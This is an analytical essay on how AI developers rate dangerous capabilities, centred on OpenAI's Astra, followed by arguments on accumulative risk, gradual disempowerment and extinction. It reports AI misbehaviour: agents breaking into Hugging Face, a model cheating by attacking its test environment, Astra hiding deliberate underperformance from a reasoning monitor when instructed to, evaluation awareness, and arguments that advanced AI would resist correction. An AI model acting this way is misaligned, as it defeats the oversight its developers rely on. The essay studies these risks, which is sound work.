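| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Assessed | Critical capability level |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Safeguards on some models, but not in the list for Opus 4.8 | Critical capability level |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Assessed | Critical capability level |
| Misalignment | Assessed as a route to cyber harm | Assessed as a risk of its own | Covered separately |
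| Manipulation | Not tracked | Not in the list for Opus 4.8 | Critical capability level |

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most interestingly in how they treat misalignment. OpenAI asks what damage Astra could do with its hacking ability if it acted without permission, and requires safeguards against that. Anthropic also judges the model's alignment itself. According to its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, it had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low" alignment risk, and it found no new concerning properties in Opus 5.

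That card also relies on Anthropic's earlier assessment of Fable 5, because Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than that model. Comparing a new model with an old one saves time, but it carries forward any mistake in the earlier assessment.

A model can also give attackers a lot of help without crossing a threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A reader who learned only that the model was below the threshold would be too reassured.

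### Three verdicts on one model

In September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level.

The low rating for self-improvement reflects tests of separate pieces of research work. In one, Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold. Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI points out that this does not show Astra can design and run the training of a leading one. The rating is consistent with Kirgis and colleagues' two case studies, in which agents managed the engineering but not the research.

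A single overall rating would leave out some of this detail. If OpenAI had called Astra "dangerous", a researcher using it to debug training code might have faced the same restrictions as someone looking for flaws in a power company's software. Separate ratings let the company concentrate its strictest controls on cyberattack, and it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

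A model's general ability is also a poor guide to its ability in a particular dangerous field. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 matches or beats larger Claude models on many practical tasks but is weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. If he is right, developers can partly control which abilities a model gains before they need any other safeguard.

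### Biology: a trial with 153 novices

OpenAI uses written tests as a proxy for whether a model helps an amateur at a laboratory bench. It says laboratory studies might change its verdict. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid,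 growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Nobody gave them a method, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

The main question, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people would complete all three core tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus.

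| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The first row shows no sign that AI helped, but it rests on nine successes in total. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

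This interval is so wide that it includes the effect the researchers designed the trial to find. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, a ratio of about 2.1. The tasks were much harder than they or the forecasters they consulted had expected. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

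Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

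The trial does give a reason to doubt very large effects, since the result would have looked quite different if mid-2025 models had made novices ten times as likely to succeed. It also shows that a written test can be a poor guide to how much a model helps in practice. Models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, but participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors a novice may not recognise, and people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. A high score on troubleshooting questions may be better evidence of how a model would help an expert than of how it would help the novice in OpenAI's High threshold.

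None of this shows that Astra is harmless in biology. The models in the trial are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out the steps of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attack harder with or without AI. OpenAI's High rating could still be too cautious, but to conclude that, the company would have to rely on a trial with nine successes.

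### Cyberattack: tests closer to the harm

A cyber test can come much closer to the event people fear, because the model attacks a computer directly and the result doesn't depend on a novice's skill. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

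Public benchmarks were of limited use in deciding this. Astra scored 100% on one that tests a model's ability to exploit known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of them had appeared in its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

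OpenAI's own experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, supervising it but giving it no ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, though the experts later found that this version lacked some of the normal protections. Astra took another 12 hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

A company called Irregular, which tests AI systems for offensive ability, ran its own trials in isolated environments.

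| Irregular's tests | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Long attacks with many steps, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Long attacks, average success rate | 59% | 27% |

Irregular estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with every available protection in place, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. These results are hard to reconcile with a threshold that refers to many hardened systems. OpenAI may have got stronger results partly because it let Astra use up to 64 helper agents and run for more than a day. The companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Someone with only Irregular's results could reasonably have rated Astra no higher than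 High. OpenAI had two successes against major products and chose the more serious rating.

Laboratory success also overstates what an attacker could do in one respect, because a copy of a system has no security staff to notice the intrusion and respond. Even so, a working break-in demonstrates the ability, so it is much stronger evidence than a correct answer about virology, which only suggests ability.

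### Capability and risk

Critics object that a model's capability creates a risk only if somebody with access to the model wants to do harm and the target is poorly defended. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point when they distinguish capability from power.

How much Astra will do for users depends heavily on their access. Under its normal safeguards, it completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw could be exploited. Through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide what to repair first, but attackers can use them too. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. Its September 2026 *System Card* describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards.

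A model's inclinations also matter. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI created a test with very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of runs. Astra, a more capable hacker with a higher capability rating, never tried.

Defenders of thresholds can accept all this. A threshold triggers safeguards, and under the frameworks the company judges risk at the final step, when it considers the model's ability and the safeguards together. Starting with ability makes sense because developers can measure it before anyone gets hurt, while they cannot measure the intentions of future users. Many routes to disaster also require the model to have a dangerous ability. For example, a model that cannot find a serious flaw in a bank's software cannot find one for a criminal.

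The weakness of this reply is that the final step is harder to test. Four private teams tried to get around Astra's safeguards and found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated searches did find new ones, and the company then took measures against them. More searching might find others, so a company can show that a model has a dangerous ability more convincingly than it can show that nobody will get around the safeguards to use it.

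### Slow harms and combined abilities

OpenAI's five criteria exclude many of the harms that worry its critics. Biased policing, for example, is severe for its victims but neither new nor instantaneous. The systemic risks that Grey and Segerie describe include people losing skills because they depend on AI, and losing any shared sense of what is true. A laboratory test of one model cannot detect these risks, because they depend on what millions of people do with many models over several years.

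The best defence of capability thresholds is that they are meant for dangers that could arrive suddenly and that society could not repair afterwards. Other harms are better tracked with tools such as employment statistics and audits of police software. This approach is fair if somebody does that tracking, but it becomes misleading when a company finds none of the dangers it tests for and presents its model as safe. Which dangers get thresholds is also partly a choice, as Google DeepMind's decision to include manipulation shows.

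Combinations of abilities are harder to handle, because they can produce the sudden harm that thresholds are meant to prevent. Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to combine several causes, and say this helps explain why isolated safety measures often fail. OpenAI accounts for some combinations within a field. For example, its cyber threat model includes users who split an attack into innocent-looking requests across several accounts.

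Combinations of capabilities from different fields are harder to classify. OpenAI found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the working notes that monitoring systems read for signs of misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra could also do much harder mathematics than GPT-5.6 Sol without written reasoning. It measured Astra at problems of about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before. The institute concluded that such abilities could help the model evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would.

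OpenAI has no tracked category for a model's ability to hide its reasoning, which is not a weapon in itself. In a model that can also break into computers, this ability could disable one of the main safeguards, the monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI studies both abilities and discusses monitoring at length, so it has not overlooked the danger, but the three ratings alone would not reveal it. A company could respond by lowering its cyber threshold for any model whose reasoning it cannot reliably monitor.

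### Tests that fall behind

Capability tests quickly become too easy to be useful. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated Astra Critical in September. By then it had dropped two of its tests for High because models were scoring near the maximum. It is considering dropping two of the four biology tests as well.

Tests also contain mistakes. In one biology test, the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some earlier versions of the model worked out that there was only one, because a label in the test's software included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test.

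More troublingly, a model could recognise a test and behave differently. In his review of *Claude Opus 4.6*, an earlier Anthropic model, Mowshowitz reported that the model could often tell evaluations from real use even when it did not say so. He agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much. In a simulation of ordinary coding work at OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

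A model that recognised a test could deliberately do badly on it. OpenAI tested whether it would notice this by telling Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra did not hide anything on these questions when the researchers only told it that they were monitoring its reasoning. The experiment shows that Astra can conceal its ability when told to, but gives no evidence that it does so by choice. Still, OpenAI admits that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

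Companies can compensate by treating a test score as a minimum, as OpenAI does, and by adding safeguards before they have confirmed a dangerous ability. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced only that the company "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra. OpenAI strengthened its controls at once and confirmed the rating more than three weeks later. This approach works if early signs appear in time, but it would not help with a model that hid an ability well enough to produce none.

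The agents that broke into Hugging Face were below OpenAI's top threshold, Critical, which it had not yet assigned to any model. Astra was not involved. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the attack, but they were switched off for the test. The assumption that safeguards matter mainly after release was more to blame than the thresholds. OpenAI now applies stricter isolation, monitoring and alignment tests to Astra inside the company too.

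### Companies judging themselves

A company that writes its own thresholds, runs the tests and grades the results has a conflict of interest. It can set a threshold that its next model won't exceed, or drop a test that has become inconvenient. OpenAI is considering retiring two biology tests whose thresholds Astra exceeds, and it expects to revise the methods and thresholds for its new Critical tests. It has a good technical reason in both cases, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's reasons are sound or just convenient. OpenAI says that setting thresholds for three of the four Critical biology tests was difficult, and it did so partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

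Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic on this point. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed with the company's decision to release that model but wrote that the process behind such decisions "is breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for the next major model.

The companies can cite outside testers. SecureBio and Irregular examined Astra before its release and reported some results that OpenAI might have preferred not to publish, such as a slightly higher rate of refusing harmless biology questions. But these testers make no decisions and depend on the company for access. The UK AI Security Institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of how well monitors would work when Astra acted as an agent.

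OpenAI's rating of Astra is also evidence that a company will sometimes give its own model a rating that costs it money. The company delayed parts of the model's development. It also warned that the new safeguards could wrongly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But a Critical rating also shows customers how capable the model is, and OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing it. The example would be more persuasive if the rating had stopped a release altogether.

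Published thresholds at least give outsiders something to check, which a bare assurance that a model is safe does not. Anyone can compare the wording of the Critical definition with Irregular's results and argue that OpenAI was too strict, or compare the biology scores with the Hong trial and question whether the tests measure the right thing. Independent evaluators with a legal right of access, and a regulator able to overrule the company, would answer more of the objection. The EU's Code of Practice moves in that direction but leaves much of the testing to developers.

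## The case that smaller harms can add up to catastrophe

Several researchers think a catastrophe could develop over many years from thousands of AI systems, none of them especially dangerous, and could end as badly as an attack by a superintelligence. Capability tests of single models would miss this kind of catastrophe.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is the risk of one abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is a superintelligence that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and kills people because they might switch it off. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken the systems people depend on, such as markets, democratic institutions and trust, until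 a triggering event causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much. Grey and Segerie have since used the same terms to divide systemic risks, and they class mass unemployment and concentrated power as accumulative.

Kasirzadeh's main example takes place in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are everywhere. Five kinds of harm have been growing for years:

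- *Manipulation:* deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible.
- *Insecurity:* criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories develop deadlier pathogens with AI, and people can no longer tell whether a document or message is genuine.
- *Surveillance and lost trust:* democracies now watch their citizens much as autocracies do, and people censor themselves.
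- *Economic instability:* automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into two rival blocs.
- *Violations of rights:* AI systems routinely breach people's privacy and single them out unfairly.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided them so deeply that governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in healthcare and communications begin to fail as conditions change. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

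The story assumes that many different AI systems cause the first disruptions, and that each disruption spreads through some parts of society but not all. It also assumes that disruptions make each other worse where they meet, as when people resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Finally, it assumes that society gets worse at correcting itself as the damage builds up, and eventually reaches a threshold beyond which even a modest disturbance can bring it down.

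The scenario is a poor test of that last assumption, because a blackout across three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy society.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows the reasoning more clearly. Let a society's resilience be the largest shock it can survive, starting at 100, and suppose that the various harms together remove 8 points a year. After *t* years its resilience is

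R = 100 − 8t

This society would survive a shock of 65 in year 4, when its resilience is 68, but the same shock would destroy it in year 5, because its resilience has fallen to 60. Investigators who looked only at the shock would find nothing unusual about it, and no single year's harm would look like the cause either.

### AI as a risk factor

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make a related argument that does not depend on a general collapse. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's term *existential risk factor* for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it is not an existential risk in itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI already in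 use, or close to it, can also be a risk factor.

| Effect of AI | Danger it adds to | How |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states over AI | Nuclear war | Tension makes a first strike more likely |
| Rivalry between states over AI | Misaligned advanced AI | Developers neglect safety to get ahead |
| False information on social media | Pandemics | Fewer people accept quarantine, masks or vaccines |
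| False information on social media | Climate change | The public cannot agree on the danger or the remedy |
| Surveillance | Permanent dictatorship | Governments gain more power over citizens |

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, harms from AI combine until society collapses. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument, AI mostly raises the chance of a danger that researchers had already identified, and the deaths come from a bomb or a virus. This argument is easier to accept because each step is familiar. Its weakness is that it does not show how much AI adds to the danger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no probabilities, and they leave aside AI's net effect, though AI might also help people deal with pandemics and climate change.

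### Gradual disempowerment

A third version needs neither a shock nor a collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by arguing that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems need people's work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders.

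If AI systems can do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply, companies that keep employing people will lose to those that do not. States will face similar pressure from rival states. A government funded by taxes on AI companies then has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive to their citizens. Automating the police and army would also remove the people who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

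Kulveit and colleagues expect that attempts to fix one system will weaken another. Suppose a government replaces lost wages with a basic income. Citizens can pay their rent, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment, people may be rich but have little say in what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, they cannot meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe if people could never regain their influence.

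Kasirzadeh describes institutions breaking down, but in this argument they may work very well. The economy could be growing, and every AI system could be doing what its owner asked. Chin conflates the two, defining gradual loss of control by a critical event that strikes a weakened society but illustrating it with a scenario in which people lose their jobs to AI and then their autonomy. The difference matters for policy because backup generators and better cybersecurity might prevent Kasirzadeh's collapse but would not help people whose government no longer needs them.

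The argument also requires AI that can replace people in almost every role. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise evidence that organisations adopt AI slowly. That is a reason to expect disempowerment to come later, but it does not show that the process would stop.

### Social and existential risks

Researchers usually treat social risks, such as discrimination and disinformation, separately from existential ones. In a 2023 interview, Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh calls this division unsound. If she is right, mass surveillance is a social risk because it harms people now, but it also contributes to existential risk in combination with other harms.

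She therefore wants a central body to oversee the development of the most advanced AI, and a network of regulators to track harms in particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system.

The argument that smaller harms can add up to catastrophe gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about disinformation, and it gives critics of the extinction warnings a reason to take the word "existential" more seriously. It isn't enough for either group to decide how to divide a budget, because a harm may contribute only slightly to existential risk. Present harms also matter regardless of this argument. Angela Lipps, who spent nearly six months in jail after a false facial recognition match, was wronged whether or not her arrest made the collapse of civilisation more likely.

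### Whether any harm could count

If small harms can add up to the end of civilisation, almost any harm might seem to qualify as existential, and the word would stop being useful. Kasirzadeh tries to prevent this by limiting her hypothesis to "critically significant" social risks, and says not all social risks have existential implications. But nobody has measured the thresholds that would show which harms are significant, so in practice the limit excludes little.

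*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supplies a stricter test: an argument for existential risk has to explain how the means of recovery become permanently unavailable. The paper expresses the existential risk that comes by way of a catastrophe as

P(existential catastrophe) = p × (1 − Q)

where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that, if it happens, it does not become existential. To take hypothetical numbers, suppose *p* is 10% and *Q* is 95%. The existential risk is then 0.5%. If years of erosion double the chance of catastrophe to 20% and reduce *Q* to 90%, it rises to 2%, four times as high.

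A harm then matters existentially only to the extent that it raises *p* or lowers *Q*. One wrongful arrest does neither noticeably, but a decade in which most voters stop believing official warnings might do both. By this standard, Kasirzadeh's scenario is least complete at the end, because it does not explain why the survivors of the wars could never rebuild.

### Recovery and resistance

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, which gives some reason to expect that people would rebuild after another collapse. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the world cannot recover from one.

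A better reply is that societies may come to fail in the same way at the same time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's past resilience to its many separate parts, which did not tend to fail together. When one country's harvest failed, another could sell it grain. If farmers in both countries relied on the same AI system, they could make the same mistake in the same season. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes how a failure could spread quickly through a food system that depends on AI for irrigation, pest control or logistics.

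Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing societies that slide towards disaster without much opposition. He says they use only feedback that makes things worse and ignore feedback that would slow the process, such as resistance from workers. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also thinks the European Union's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb job losses that would cause turmoil elsewhere.

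His criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and asks at what point stabilising feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to resist but find it increasingly difficult, partly because governments could use AI to predict protests and stop them. They add that a country that limits AI to protect its citizens may lose economic power to countries that do not. Resistance is also not always reassuring, since Jedlička himself expects serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who have lost out to it, perhaps before very advanced AI exists.

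Suppose that each year the society in the earlier calculation also repairs a fixed share of the resilience it had lost by the start of that year. The last row assumes that the harms reinforce each other, so the yearly damage starts at 8 points and grows by 20% a year. All the numbers are again invented.

| | Resilience after 4 years | After 5 years | After 6 years | First year in which a shock of 65 causes collapse |
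|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 68 | 60 | 52 | 5 |
| Repairs 10% of the loss each year | 72.5 | 67.2 | 62.5 | 6 |
| Repairs 25% of the loss each year | 78.1 | 75.6 | 73.7 | Never |
| Repairs 25%, but damage grows | 68.8 | 60.0 | 50.1 | 5 |

Slow repair delays the collapse by only a year. With faster repair, resilience levels off at 68, where each year's repairs equal the new damage, and the shock never becomes fatal. But if the damage keeps growing, the same rate of repair is not enough. Kasirzadeh and Jedlička disagree mainly about which of the last two rows is more realistic. Pointing out that AI does harm or that societies adapt can't settle this, since both are true in both rows.

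### Attempts to measure accumulation

Settling whether smaller harms can add up to catastrophe would take real data, and there is little so far. Kasirzadeh leaves measuring thresholds to later work and calls for computer simulations. Kulveit and colleagues list tipping points as an open question and suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create themselves, among other things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) still calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

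Some researchers are trying to measure resilience. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is to harm from AI, how well it could respond immediately after a shock, and what it is doing to reduce the danger in the longer term. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to AI companies and stresses that resilience is always to a particular threat. A country might be ready for a blackout but not for a pandemic, and a single score like the one in the calculation above would hide that difference.

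The largest dataset concerns individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some conversations, Claude endorsed a user's belief that other people were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send. Some users regretted sending such messages, and one wrote that "it wasn't me".

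Two findings are relevant to whether these harms accumulate. Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs usually increased as a conversation went on. In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe problems seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed. Users also rated conversations with these problems more highly than average, so training models to please users could make the problems worse.

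Two of the study's four authors were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They suggest the two subjects are linked because, before AI replaces workers, people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people using AI defer to it too much, important work will stop reflecting what anyone values. The study did not measure whether this is happening. It could examine only single conversations, and a society can lose influence over its institutions even if every chatbot gives excellent advice.

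A mathematical model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) also deals with one person at a time. It distinguishes control, the ability to steer events, from luck, so a person who receives rewards whatever they do has no control. None of this work yet includes a comparable index for a whole society.

Following the same people for years would give better evidence, but it would still be hard to interpret. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of someone who becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant. The assistant may have caused the isolation, or the person may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Averages can also hide differences between people. In research on teenagers, social media use was associated with better moods for some and worse moods for others. Li and colleagues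 also warn against assuming that repeated use is harmful, since people in some studies felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion.

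## The case for keeping extinction a separate category

Geoffrey Hinton sees other dangers from AI besides extinction. After leaving Google in 2023, he gave PBS an interview, *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, in which he listed fake news, political polarisation, job losses and bias. He then said he wanted to talk about "a different risk", that a superintelligent AI would take control from people. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, which he wrote with Yoshua Bengio and others for the journal *Science* in 2024, divides the risks similarly, into large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control.

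People who accept such distinctions but still treat extinction as a separate category have three main reasons. Nobody could recover from extinction or learn from it, extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and defences that work against today's AI might fail against much more capable systems. Someone can reject one of these reasons and keep the others.

### No second attempt

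Many safety rules exist because something went wrong. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause, and manufacturers change the design. After a wrongful arrest, a city can forbid its police to rely on a facial recognition match. In both cases people suffer serious harm first, but others learn from it. A government that waits for the first disaster before it acts may still do a reasonable job of preventing plane crashes, but the same policy would fail for extinction because nobody would be left to act afterwards.

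Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, so irreversibility alone does not set extinction apart. Extinction is different because it leaves no survivors. After other deaths, the people who remain can normally compensate the family, punish whoever was responsible and change the law.

The argument from irreversibility also applies to existential catastrophes that people would survive, such as an inescapable dystopia. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* proposes using "existential risk" mainly for extinction, because most of the public debate is about extinction. This would make the debate easier to follow, but people under a dictatorship that AI had made permanent would have no second chance either. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to set apart all permanent catastrophes, not just extinction.

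A possible objection is that smaller failures will come first and developers will learn from them. OpenAI, for example, tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But this is enough only if lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones.

### Future generations

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years.

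With 8 billion people alive, a war that killed 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion and leave 80 million. Killing the survivors too would add only about 1% to the deaths. But if the survivors would have rebuilt, and humanity would have continued for another 10,000 years with 8 billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years, then the deaths of the last 80 million would also prevent a trillion future lives.

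Some philosophers reply that people who never exist lose nothing, because there is nobody to suffer the loss. On that view, extinction is still the worst outcome, but only slightly worse than a disaster that leaves a few thousand survivors. This makes the case for a separate category much weaker. The case for preventing extinction stays strong, since extinction would kill everyone now alive.

### Defences against a more capable opponent

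A flood wall holds back water that is not looking for a way around it. A defence against an intelligent opponent has to survive the opponent's attempts to defeat it, so it may fail when the opponent improves. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs the usual argument that this could happen with AI:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.
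2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, gains resources, becomes more capable and prevents changes to its goal. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*.
3. A system that can improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly and soon far exceed human ability.
4. When people notice that the goal is wrong and try to correct it, the system has a reason to resist.
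5. If it is by then much better than people at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses, it will probably anticipate what they try.

In this argument, the last two steps make this risk different in kind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the owner of a robot that steals paperclips to switch it off and have it redesigned, but that works only while the owner can still switch it off.

Every step of this argument is open to dispute, and evidence from current systems does not confirm the whole argument. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

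Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* reduces the argument that AI will destroy humanity to two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false, which could happen in four ways. Technical barriers could stop progress, governments could ban the research, powerful systems could have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

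Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four barriers has a 50% chance of saving humanity if the ones before it have failed. The chance that all four fail is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But a system that can hide hostile goals from its developers may also be able to evade monitoring. If that leaves the last barrier with only a 10% chance of working, the chance that all four fail rises to about 11%. Several defences offer less protection than their number suggests when one ability can defeat more than one of them.

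Critics complain that no present evidence could refute claims about systems so different from existing ones. In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that current training methods would produce AIs with alien preferences, and that these AIs would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs, replied that their arguments are not based on evidence. A commenter in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* answered with examples of strange behaviour, including the chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler. Grok's owner could still withdraw it, so the example is better evidence that AI can behave bizarrely than that people will be unable to correct it.

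The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects self-improving AI to become so capable that any calculation of what it "can't possibly do" will be irrelevant. The most detailed public calculation of this kind comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, explains its method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. The collapse of society alone would not have disproved it. They considered only whether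 an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

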